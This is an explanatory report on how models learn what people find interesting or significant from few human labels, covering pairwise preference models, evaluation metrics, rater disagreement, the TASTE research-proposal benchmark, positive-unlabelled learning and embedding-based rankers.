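# Learning what people find interesting or significant from few labelled examples

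## The problem: many outputs, few human judgements

Computer programs can now produce proofs, research proposals, pictures and dialogue faster than people can review them. One response is to learn what people find interesting or significant. People judge a small sample of the outputs, and a model learns to predict their judgements and then ranks the remaining outputs. People have usually judged only a tiny part of a generator's output space (everything it could produce), so the method depends on how much the model can learn about the rest from a few judgements.

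The AI company OpenAI released 722 machine-written mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026, far more than mathematicians could take in, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Reading the papers takes longer. Many run past 100 pages, and mathematicians will probably need years to work out what they achieve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). As Gangloff (2026) writes in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, "As generation becomes cheap, selection becomes the bottleneck." People had already done part of the selecting for OpenAI's model, which was given about 4,000 known open problems, but a program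 that chooses its own questions lacks that help.

### Interest and its neighbours

Interest is the degree to which something makes a person want to look at it or think about it further. Significance is how much a result matters to a field or a purpose, whether or not it catches attention at once. One of the October results concerns how irrational pi is, roughly how well fractions can approximate it. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports the verdict that it may be the most fun result of the release but not necessarily the most important. By contrast, Gangloff notes that many authors cite technical lemmas because their proofs need them, without finding them interesting. Interest is often why someone posed an open problem in the first place. Jordana Cepelewicz, maths editor at Quanta Magazine, describes such problems in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) as interesting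 journeys more than requests for a practical answer.

Novelty is distance from what already exists. A generalisation can be new but dull if its proof routinely adapts an old one, while a reformulation can shorten many proofs without adding a new fact (both examples are Gangloff's). Novelty also differs from surprise, which requires a prior belief that the result contradicts. *Cube Query Interestingness* (Gkitsakis, Kaloudis and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to pick out database queries worth an analyst's time, describes an analyst who expects sales in Athens of about 100,000 and finds less than half that. An analyst with no expectation would learn something new from the same figure but would not be surprised.

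Difficulty is how hard a result was to obtain, which depends on the prover as well as on the theorem. A routine computation can need a long proof, whereas Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. People can judge interest separately from difficulty, though language models tend to link the two. Quality covers correctness and workmanship. A machine could derive true statements from the axioms, a procedure that early AI researchers nicknamed the British Museum algorithm, and every line would be correct but almost none worth reading. An important result can also come with poor workmanship. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit, in *Slopocalypse* (2026), found the October release sloppy at every level, yet it includes a paper that other readers rate very highly.

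That paper claims that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) rates its significance as unprecedented if the proof is right, and its practicality as none. It rates its originality as "nothing much", with a question mark, based on another commentator's opinion. A single rating of good or bad would combine these judgements, and no model could recover them from it.

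### Why people have to judge

Whether a proof is valid does not depend on who is judging it. If someone writes it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check every step, and the result settles the matter for everyone who agrees on the statement being proved. A person still has to confirm that the formal version matches the intended claim, and this can go wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper.

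Interest has no such check, because it depends on the reader as well as the output. Gkitsakis and colleagues, reviewing the psychology, describe it as an emotion that moves people to learn and explore. It arises when something seems new or complex to a person but also understandable. Both judgements depend on what the person already knows, so interest differs between people and changes in the same person over time. In Gkitsakis and colleagues' own user study, surprise mattered less as a session went on and novelty mattered somewhat more. Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti (2024), in *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry*, expect the properties that make a theorem interesting to vary by century, place and society, and even with what a teacher is teaching.

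Quaresma and colleagues also offer a formal argument, but it has little bearing on whether a model can score one finished theorem. Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation, shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the set of things the program recognises has a given non-trivial property. From this they infer that no algorithm can decide, for every theorem-producing program, whether it finds interesting theorems. Rice's theorem also rules out a general test for whether a program produces at least one formula with an even number of symbols, yet anyone can count the symbols in a given formula. The obstacle to an automatic check is that interest depends on the reader, so the evidence has to come from readers.

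### Measures written by hand

For decades, researchers who built discovery programs wrote the measure of interest themselves. Douglas Lenat's AM, described in his 1976 Stanford thesis, started from about a hundred elementary concepts, mostly from set theory, and extended them with some 250 hand-written rules. Some of these rules scored how interesting a concept or task was, and AM worked next on the task with the highest score. It arrived at prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, but its rules were a poor guide to the concepts it reached later. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also modify its own rules. Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, from the 1980s, conjectured inequalities between numerical properties of graphs (networks of points and links). One of its tests kept a new bound only if, for at least one stored graph, it was sharper than every bound already kept. Simon Colton's HR built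 conjectures from examples of concepts and ranked the concepts by a weighted sum of measures such as novelty and simplicity, with weights the user could set.

Nobody had shown that such measures match what people value. Quaresma and colleagues list eight from the literature, including the number of symbols in a formula and the number of inferences behind it, and call them speculative and still in need of validation by experts. One of the eight, usefulness, counts contributions to the proofs of further *interesting* theorems, so it requires already knowing which theorems are interesting. Gangloff compares measures with human choices in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, where contributors list the main results of a file in its documentation. Ranking theorems by the ratio of proof length to statement length puts a main result above another theorem of the same subfield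 in 68.5% of pairs. A weighted combination of many measures, with weights fitted to the contributors' choices, does so in 78.3%. The combination still uses the old measures as inputs, but learning replaces the author's guess at their weights. According to Gangloff, most recent systems for automated mathematics still rank by a single criterion.

### Filters, reward models and judges

A filter is a model that keeps some outputs and discards the rest. It can be as simple as the first stage that Quaresma and colleagues describe, a rule that discards tautologies and conjectures with a known counterexample. A reward model learns from human judgements to give each output a score. Developers use these scores to rank outputs or to train a generator to produce higher-scoring ones, and they can turn any score into a filter by choosing a cut-off.

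A language-model judge is a language model prompted to rate or compare outputs, usually without training on the labels at hand. Gangloff's judge, the openly available Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rates a theorem from 0 (a routine technical lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark). He averages the digits, weighting each by the probability that the model gives it, so 60% on 3 and 40% on 4 make a score of 3.4. He hides the theorem's name because it could reveal that the theorem is famous. His prompt asks how interesting a result is but explains this as "how significant or central would working mathematicians consider it", so the score mixes interest with significance.

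### From labels to scores

People can label outputs by rating each one on a scale or by choosing which of two they prefer. A rating shows where an output stands relative to all the other rated outputs, but people use scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. A pairwise comparison avoids this problem but gives less information per question. A hundred outputs also make 4,950 pairs, so people compare only some of them, and a model has to infer the rest.

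The usual model for this is Bradley–Terry, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Each output has a single score s, and

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

Suppose A has score 2 and B has score 1. The exponent is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, so people should choose A over B about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If a third output C has score 0, the formula also gives a probability of 0.88 that people prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared those two.

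Fitting adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. In a reward model, the score is a function of the output's content, either a weighted sum of features or a neural network. Fitting then adjusts the function, which can also score outputs that no one has compared.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The scores can therefore rank outputs without showing whether any of them is worth reading. Giving each output a single score also hides disagreement. If half of a group always prefers A and the other half always prefers B, the best fit gives A and B equal scores, as it would if no one had a preference.

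### Measuring a score against people

When labels are yes-or-no, as with Mathlib's main results, the standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if a model gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two theorems that people singled out, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 to three that they passed over, there are six pairs with one theorem from each group. The model orders five of them correctly and gets only the pair scored 0.4 and 0.7 wrong, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. Gangloff's 78.3% of pairs is an AUROC of 0.783.

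AUROC does not depend on how rare the positives are, so it is easy to compare across datasets, but it is also easy to overrate when positives are rare. Gangloff's corpus contains 237,115 theorems, of which 3,205 count as main results. A filter with an AUROC near 0.78 might keep 70% of the main results and 30% of everything else. It would then keep about 2,200 main results and some 70,000 other theorems, so roughly one in 32 of the theorems it kept would be a main result. This is clearly better than chance, but a reader with time for only fifty theorems, drawn at random from those kept, would still find mostly ordinary ones.

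People do not fully predict one another's labels, so a model should be compared with the human ceiling, which is how well one person or group predicts the labels of another, rather than with a perfect score. Suppose two mathematicians judge the same 100 pairs of theorems and agree on 75, where chance agreement would be 50. A model that agrees with one of them on 70 has covered 20 of the 25 points between chance and human agreement.

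A model trained on many people's judgements can exceed person-to-person agreement, so "ceiling" is a little too strong a word. If the two mathematicians share an underlying order and each departs from it independently on 15% of pairs, they agree when both follow it or both depart from it. This happens with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or about 0.75. A model that had learned the shared order perfectly would agree with each of them on 85% of pairs. But a model that exceeds person-to-person agreement does not necessarily judge better than an expert who has thought hard about one case.

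### Scarcity and coverage

All of these measures evaluate a model only on outputs like the ones people labelled. Labels tend to come from a few regions of the output space, such as published theorems or the samples of one generator, and many scoring functions can fit them equally well. Suppose the labelled theorems with long proofs are also the ones that use many earlier results. A model that rewards long proofs and a model that rewards the use of many earlier results will then agree on all the labelled examples. They will disagree sharply about a long computation that uses almost no earlier results, and no label shows which model is right.

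Gangloff's data contain a case of this within a single library. Mathlib's documentation lists main definitions as well as main results, and the weights he learned on theorems reach an AUROC of 0.522 on definitions, barely above chance. Weights fitted to labels on the definitions themselves reach 0.609, which is better but still below the 0.783 for theorems, because the value of a definition depends largely on how it is later used, which can't be seen from its form.

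"Few labels" can refer to two problems with different remedies. The first is scarcity, where people have judged too few outputs from a source and the fitted weights are therefore unstable. More labels from that source, or better use of the existing ones, reduce the error. The second is distribution shift, a difference between the outputs people labelled and those the model is used on. A million more labels on theorems might not improve the model's performance on definitions. Developers commonly set aside a random tenth of the labels and test the model on them, but this only measures the error from scarcity, because that tenth comes from the same regions as the rest. To detect distribution shift, a developer has to withhold a whole kind of output from training and then ask people to judge outputs of that kind.

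## Where the labels come from and how much noise they carry

A developer can get direct labels either by asking people to judge outputs or by collecting choices that people made earlier for their own reasons, such as naming a theorem, putting a paper on a reading list or clicking on a link. Asking costs more, but the developer decides which outputs people see and gets judgments of the dull ones too. Earlier choices are plentiful and nearly free, but they record only what someone picked out.

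### Asking people

*Are Some Tweets More Interesting Than Others?* (Alonso, Marshall and Najork, 2013) describes a study in which five paid workers judged whether each of 1,870 randomly chosen tweets was interesting. A majority found 113 of the tweets interesting, about 6%, and all five found only six interesting. The paper reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.037, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That value looks too low, because the vote counts published for the same tweets give an alpha of about 0.19. For example, 41 tweets got four "interesting" votes out of five, while independent voting at the same overall rate would produce about two such tweets. Agreement was weak by either figure, but better than chance.

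To find a fixable cause of the low agreement, Alonso and colleagues added a question with a checkable answer, the number of hashtags in the tweet. Removing the workers who did badly on it made no significant difference. They also tried tweets from well-known news organisations. Workers found 21% to 29% of these interesting, compared with 12% of random tweets, but alpha stayed below 0.08.

Averages over many people are much steadier. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) had 63 people recruited online rate how interesting contest mathematics problems were, from 0 to 100. When they split the raters in half, one half's average ratings accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's (an R² of 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.87).

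This result is compatible with a lot of individual disagreement. An R² of 0.72 is a correlation r of about 0.85 between the two averages. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters:

r_average = k × r_single / (1 + (k − 1) × r_single)

With about 15 raters per problem in each half, a correlation of 0.85 between the two halves' averages implies a correlation of only about 0.27 between two individual raters. A developer who wants to know what a crowd typically finds interesting can therefore get stable labels by paying for enough raters, but few projects can afford thirty experts per item.

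### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested what a handful of experts can provide. It studied research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing before the outcome is known, in AI safety (research on preventing harm from AI systems). The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team added some of its own. After selection, 45 questions remained. The same model then wrote 80 new proposals per question, which automatic grading and some human review cut to three per question, or 135 in all.

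Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, judged the proposals. Four of them judged the three proposals for each question. Working alone, they first scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had 90 minutes for solo work and 60 minutes for discussion for every five questions, or about ten minutes per proposal.

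The two pairs did not talk to each other about the question, so one pair's scores could be used to check the other's. Baig and colleagues took one researcher's preference between two proposals and counted how often the researchers in the other pair shared it. The table gives these agreement rates for proposals written for the same question, with the number of comparisons (ties excluded) in brackets. Agreement by chance would be 50%.

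| Stated confidence | Working alone | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

The headline improvement, from 53% to 68%, compares all the solo judgements with the most confident fifth of the judgements after discussion. Agreement over all judgements fell slightly. Discussion may have shown the researchers which of their opinions were poorly supported, making a "strong" confidence rating more informative afterwards. Simple averaging does not explain the gain, since agreement was 57% when Baig and colleagues averaged the strong-confidence solo scores with the partner's instead of letting the two talk.

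The 68% is based on only 58 comparisons, 30 of them from one researcher, whose agreement rose only from 59% to 62%. The six others who reported strong confidence after discussion also improved, some of them a lot, but each had only two to eight comparisons.

Requiring a gap of at least two points between the scores raised agreement further, to 83%, though only 18 comparisons met this requirement. There are far more pairs of proposals from different questions. Often no one outside the original pair of researchers had scored both proposals, so the team sampled an outside score for each separately. On these pairs, the two-point rule raised agreement from 64% to 79% and left 135 comparisons. The rule had little effect without discussion. Among strong-confidence solo judgements that met it, agreement was 59% for proposals from different questions and 46% for proposals from the same question.

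### Why the researchers disagreed

The team recorded the discussions and had a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, summarise 129 disagreements and sort them by main cause. The percentages are rough because a language model assigned the causes. In 23% of cases the researchers made different predictions, for instance about how well a technique would generalise. In 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Confusing text accounted for 6%, uncertainty about how far a proposal had to answer its question accounted for 5%, and the rest had other causes.

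Slower reading, clearer writing and a literature search might remove most of the last four named causes, which make up 37% of the total, but the first two, at 44%, would remain. In one recorded case, a researcher preferred a simple first test of whether jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) leave detectable traces, but her partner found the idea unoriginal. Each understood the other's reason and both kept their rankings, so an average of their scores would describe neither opinion.

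One response is to ask about each criterion separately. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) did this for 951 critiques of arguments in philosophy, AI safety and politics. They scored each critique on criteria including strength, correctness, clarity and how central its target was to the argument, then gave it an overall score.

This helps only partly, because raters draw the boundaries between criteria differently. Four people rated a critique of approval voting, a system in which voters may back as many candidates as they like. Their strength scores ran from 0.55 to 0.94, yet their overall scores all fell between 0.27 and 0.35. The rater who gave the highest strength score gave almost the lowest centrality score. Much of the disagreement was therefore about which criterion a flaw belonged under. Cooper and colleagues advise using the product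 of strength and centrality, never either score alone. Like the TASTE researchers, they discuss large disagreements and revise ratings, but they keep every original rating, so later users can measure how much the discussion changed them.

### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

To build a test for models, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if the same researcher had reported strong confidence on both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, and one proposal appeared in 40 of them. They then limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92.

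Those pairs cover 50 proposals, so 85 of the original 135 do not appear. Four of the ten researchers supply none of the labels, while one supplies 38 and another 27. The test therefore mostly measures how well a model predicts the taste of two people, although all ten helped to check the labels.

The estimate that researchers would score 77% comes from the 85 pairs on which the outside scores were not tied. It depends somewhat on which surplus pairs the team dropped, and random choices gave estimates from 70% to 82%. Without the four most frequent proposals, 52 pairs remain and the estimate falls to about 70%. In their summary, Baig and colleagues give a stricter estimate of 83%, which uses only outside researchers who had scored both proposals and covers just 50 of the 92 pairs. In every version, pairs were chosen using the labelling researcher's own scores and confidence, regardless of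 whether anyone else agreed, so the selection did not create the agreement, although it did favour easy pairs.

### How models did on the pairs

The team tested 19 models. Each model saw the researchers' instructions and two proposals, and gave a probability that a particular researcher had scored the first one higher. The team averaged the answers over both orders of the proposals, and over versions with and without the original question. Fable 5 did best, at 60%. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached 59%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. Only Fable 5 scored above the range expected from guessing, and only narrowly. With 92 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points, so the order of the models means little.

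The gap between 60% and 77% should also be interpreted carefully, because the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models had not. Researchers' confident solo judgements with a two-point gap agreed with outsiders' judgements 59% of the time across questions. This comparison is loose, since the pairs differ and solo ratings on both sides add noise. Still, these data give little reason to think one researcher reading alone for a few minutes would beat the best model.

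More reasoning before the answer helped Fable 5, which rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. When it scored each proposal without seeing the other, it rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both formats.

Reversing the order of the two proposals shifted some models' probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points on average. Part of this shift is instability, because asking again in the same order also changed the answers. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, even though averaging over both orders cancels any simple preference for the first or second position.

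Seeing the original question misled the models too, although the instructions told everyone to judge the idea and not how well it answered the question. When both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 was right on 31% of pairs with the question visible and 47% with it hidden. When the proposals answered different questions, it was right on 69% of pairs with the questions visible. There are only 18 same-question pairs, but hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models on them by 17 points.

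In a further test, the same five models judged which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. Their overall preferences correlated strongly with their importance judgements (0.56 to 0.83), but those judgements correlated only weakly with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty judgements correlated better with the researchers' choices (0.36 to 0.51). So the models could already recognise a property that went with those choices, but novelty had little influence on their own preferences.

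The team tried to correct this by showing models the researchers' scores and comments on 30 other questions, in addition to the instructions. Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' written justifications were often crude. In one, a model concluded that a certain researcher marks down proposals based on synthetic data and likes security measurements on real software, and chose accordingly. Baig and colleagues regard such rules as flawed heuristics and left examples out of the main results. A rule like this can be a reasonable way to predict one person's next score on similar material, but it is a poor substitute for taste when the topics change.

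### Clear cases and close ones

Someone choosing projects usually has to decide between proposals that look about equally good. Of the 1,071 overall scores in the full data, 776 were a 2 or a 3, and two such scores are never two points apart, so the filter removes the most ordinary comparisons. A model that did well on the remaining pairs could probably discard weak proposals but might still be no help in choosing from a shortlist. People also often have to choose between rival answers to one question, and the benchmark has only those 18 pairs of that kind.

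Clear cases are still worth using because, where researchers agree no more often than chance, one researcher's label carries no information about another's, and no test built on such labels can separate a good model from a bad one. TASTE compared model-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, and each side won about half the time. But the raters also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the proposals could have been equally good or the labels could have been mostly noise.

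Clear cases are more useful for showing that a model fails than for showing that it works. If a model scores near chance on pairs that a researcher confidently rated two points apart, it is unlikely to do better on closer pairs. A high score on the clear pairs wouldn't show whether the model can judge the close ones.

A small blind trial suggests that close cases are hard for people to judge. In December 2025 Baig and colleagues picked two proposals written by a language model as the best of 40 and entered them in the first round of selection for the fellowship programme. The selectors, who did not know the proposals' origin, ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last. The team's careful choice evidently did not predict what other experts would choose, though two proposals are too few to prove much.

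### Selections people have already made

A mathematician who names a theorem has often thought about it for much longer than ten minutes, and wasn't paid by a benchmark's developer to do so. But such selections contain no rejections. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018), a survey of methods for this problem, uses web advertising as an example. The pages a person visits show what interests them, but the pages they never visited are not necessarily uninteresting. Such data are called positive-unlabelled because some of the positive examples are labelled and everything else could be positive or negative.

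Unlabelled data can contain many positives. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked with a specialist database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. They took 4,906 random records from a general protein database, excluding any already in the specialist one. A manual search found that 348 of them, about 7%, belonged in the specialist database.

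The simplest approach is to train an ordinary classifier to separate labelled items from unlabelled ones. If x stands for an item's features, the classifier estimates P(labelled | x), the probability that an item with those features has a label. The developer wants P(interesting | x). An item gets a label only if it is interesting and someone picks it out, so

P(labelled | x) = P(interesting | x) × P(labelled | interesting, x)

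Elkan and Noto assume that the last factor is the same for every interesting item. Call it c, the share of interesting items that get a label. Dividing by c gives their correction:

P(interesting | x) = P(labelled | x) / c

Suppose people label a fifth of the interesting theorems, so c = 0.2, and the classifier gives a theorem a 0.1 probability of being labelled. The corrected probability that the theorem is interesting is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, whereas the uncorrected 0.1 would suggest that it is probably dull.

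That figure covers all theorems with those features, labelled or not. The probability is a little lower if this theorem has no label. Of every 100 theorems with those features, 50 are interesting and 10 of those have a label, which leaves 40 interesting ones among the 90 unlabelled. The probability is therefore 40/90, or about 0.44. Elkan and Noto also use this probability in training. They enter each unlabelled item twice, once as interesting and once as uninteresting, with weights of 0.44 and 0.56 in this example.

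Dividing every probability by the same constant c leaves their order unchanged, so someone who only wants the fifty most promising theorems can use the uncorrected classifier without knowing c. A developer does need c to set a probability cut-off or to estimate how many of the theorems a filter keeps are interesting. In the earlier Mathlib example, roughly one in 32 of the theorems the filter kept was a listed main result. If the contributors had listed a random fifth of the interesting theorems, about five in 32 of those kept would be interesting.

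To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average the classifier's output over labelled examples that they kept out of training. In a simulation with a true c of 0.2, twenty such examples gave an estimate of 0.193. The method works best when the features nearly determine which items are positive. Suppose instead that a typical labelled theorem has only a 60% chance of being interesting, given its features. The classifier's output for it is then 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the estimate of c is too low and the corrected probabilities are too high. This is probably the usual case for interest, since two theorems with similar features can differ in whether anyone cares about them.

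### When fame decides what gets a label

The correction assumes that labels fall at random among the interesting items. But people name and list results partly because they have heard of them, so an interesting theorem in a crowded field is more likely to get a label than an equally interesting one in an obscure field. Bekker and Davis give similar examples from advertising, where people click on an ad partly because of its position on the page, and from medicine, where whether a sick person gets a diagnosis depends partly on income. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) say in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that most positive-unlabelled data have some such bias, because the labelled examples may be easier to obtain or more obviously positive.

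With this bias, the chance that an interesting item gets a label varies with its features, so a single c no longer describes it. Suppose theorem A belongs to a famous family in which 40% of theorems are interesting and people label 40% of the interesting ones. The classifier gives it 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Theorem B belongs to an obscure family in which 80% are interesting but people label only 10% of those, so it gets 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Dividing both by an overall c of 0.2 gives 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, when the correct values are 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B. The division again leaves the ranking unchanged, but here the classifier had already ranked the two theorems in the wrong order.

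Bekker and Davis describe a less harmful bias, in which people are more likely to label an item the more clearly positive it is. The uncorrected classifier then gives wrong probabilities but still ranks items properly. It is therefore safe to learn a ranking from a list that favours the most strikingly interesting theorems, but not from one that favours large fields, old results or well-known authors, unless those happen to correlate with interest.

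A developer who knew how likely each kind of item is to be labelled could divide by that probability instead of by c, but usually nobody knows it. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (2025) notes that existing methods either have to estimate these probabilities or make overly restrictive assumptions about how people choose which items to label.

Asking people for a modest number of judgements can supply the missing information. Suppose two fields have 1,000 theorems each, and an existing list names 40 from the first and 5 from the second. People judge a random sample from each field and find 10% of the theorems interesting in both. Each field then has about 100 interesting theorems, so c, the fraction of them that the list names, is about 0.4 in the first field and 0.05 in the second. The developer can correct each field using its own value of c. The judges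 must mean roughly the same thing by "interesting" as the compilers of the list did. Each theorem also needs several judges, because when interesting theorems are rare, even a low rate of wrong approvals inflates the count.

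## Pretrained models as the source of generalisation

Many scoring functions can fit the same few labels. Most recent systems narrow the choice with a pretrained model, a neural network already trained on a very large collection of human text or images. The model turns each output into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and outputs that people would group together tend to get similar embeddings. For example, a photograph of a heron gets an embedding close to that of a kingfisher and far from that of a car park.

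CLIP, an image model that OpenAI published in 2021, shows where this grouping comes from. OpenAI trained it on web images and their captions so that each image's embedding was close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. Images that people describe in similar words therefore end up with similar embeddings. A language model learns by predicting the next word of human text, which also pushes it to represent distinctions that people make in writing.

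If interest varies smoothly across the groupings in a pretrained model's embeddings, the few labels are needed only to establish which way it increases. Developers can fit a small classifier to the embeddings, train the model further on the labels, or prompt it for a judgement.

### A linear score on frozen embeddings

The cheapest method leaves the pretrained model unchanged, or "frozen". A developer computes the embedding e(x) of each labelled output x and scores the output with a weighted sum of the embedding's d numbers:

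s(x) = w · e(x) = w₁e₁(x) + … + w_d e_d(x)

Fitting sets only the weights w. With pairwise comparisons, s(x) is the score in the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose an embedding had just two numbers, one high for nature and the other high for crowds, and the fitted weights were 1.2 and −0.8. An image at (0.9, 0.1) would score 1.0 and an image at (0.2, 0.7) would score −0.32, so people should prefer the first about 79% of the time. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and few have such a clear meaning. But w still defines one direction in the space, and outputs further along it score higher.

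Under this formula, a label also changes the scores of outputs that nobody has judged. When someone prefers x to y, one step of gradient descent, the usual fitting method, adds a small multiple of e(x) − e(y) to w. The score of any other output z then changes by the same multiple of e(z) · (e(x) − e(y)), so it rises if z's embedding has a larger dot product with x's than with y's. A vote for the heron over the car park therefore also raises the kingfisher's score.

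Abdullahu and Grabner (2025), in *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, built a ranker of this kind for photographs. They took 1,000 images from the photo-sharing site Flickr and paid five workers per image to say whether it interested them. The workers and GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, both answered yes for almost every image, so their answers could not be used to rank the images. Abdullahu and Grabner then put each image into five random pairs, 2,500 in all, and asked five workers which image in each pair was more interesting. At least four of the five agreed on 56% of the pairs, compared with the 37.5% expected if they had answered at random. The workers earned one cent per answer and often explained their choice with a word like "nice", so carelessness may account for some of the disagreement.

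GPT-4o judged every pair twice, once with the images in each order. In 36% of pairs it picked whichever image came second, and Abdullahu and Grabner discarded those pairs, which left 1,599. They trained the ranker, a single set of weights on CLIP embeddings, on half of the data and tested it on the other half, repeating this for 50 random splits. The ranker therefore learned from at most about 800 labelled pairs in each split.

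They also trained the same ranker on GPT-4o's choices and on the choices implied by other scores, such as an image's number of comments. The table shows how often each version predicted the workers' and GPT-4o's choices on held-out pairs. The figures closely match those for pairs where at least four workers agreed, so they probably describe the clearer cases.

| Source of the training choices | Predicts workers' choices | Predicts GPT-4o's choices |
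|---|---|---|
| Workers | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 84.8% |
| Model of which images many Flickr users favour | 69.6% | 69.1% |
| Image-aesthetics model | 69.0% | 73.6% |
| Number of comments on Flickr | 66.6% | 70.2% |
| Written descriptions of an interesting image | 61.5% | 63.2% |
| Model of how memorable an image is | 34.7% | 38.3% |

Replacing the workers' labels with GPT-4o's lowered performance by about four points, which is a small loss if machine labels are much cheaper. GPT-4o also wrote the descriptions. Abdullahu and Grabner averaged the CLIP embeddings of 250 of them and scored each image by its similarity to the average. This method needs no labelled images, but a direction learned in the same space from at most 800 human choices performed much better.

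The result also depends on the embedding and the dataset. With DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, the ranker trained on workers' labels reached only 67.1% accuracy. Abdullahu and Grabner suggest that captions gave CLIP some supervision that DINOv2 lacked. When they applied the approach to Int10k, a dataset of film images for video summarisation, accuracy fell to about 59% with either kind of label.

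Frozen embeddings typically fail when they don't record the property that interests people, because no choice of w can then reward it. In *Relational Visual Similarity*, Nguyen, Mo and colleagues (2025) give the example of a row of matches at successive stages of burning and a row of bananas at successive stages of ripening. People see the same idea in both, but CLIP mostly captures what the objects look like. The team retrieved each test image's nearest neighbour under several models and had GPT-4o score, from 0 to 10, how far the two images shared an underlying logic. CLIP's neighbours averaged 5.91, and those of the team's own vision-language model averaged 6.77. Retraining CLIP on the same data raised its score, but it remained below the team's model.

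### Fine-tuning on the labels

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on the labelled outputs, which changes its weights and lets it develop features that its original embeddings lacked. The input is the full text or image, and the target is the human label. Because a large model can memorise a small set of labels, many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each large weight matrix fixed and learns only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 weights to learn, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix.

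Nguyen and colleagues used LoRA to build a filter for images that contain an idea, such as a heart made of strawberries, rather than plain pictures of a sofa. Annotators looked for a pattern or logic that could help someone create or link to another image, and labelled about 1,300 images as positive and 11,000 as negative. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights that accepts images and text, to answer yes or no. They ran it on images from LAION-2B, a very large collection of web images and captions. It kept about 0.7% of them, and the resulting dataset has 114,881 images.

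The filter agreed with human judgements 93% of the time, but always answering "no" would match 89% of the training labels. Nguyen and colleagues do not say which images the 93% comes from, or whether the filter had already seen them in training. If the filter keeps only 0.7% of web images, it can wrongly keep at most that share, but wrongly keeping 0.35% would make half of the final collection dull. Neither figure measures how many interesting images the filter threw away.

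In *IntrEx*, Tan, Parvatham and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to predict interest in online English lessons. They used an existing collection of 260 chatroom conversations between two teachers and twelve students. People who had learned English as a second language imagined themselves as the teacher or the student and rated the other's messages from 0 to 4. For comparison, they also saw a version of each message that a language model had made deliberately boring. In one round, 48 people rated 5,801 stretches of conversation, each covering one activity or topic. In another, 96 people rated 7,118 single turns. Each item was rated by three people, who agreed more on the stretches than on the turns.

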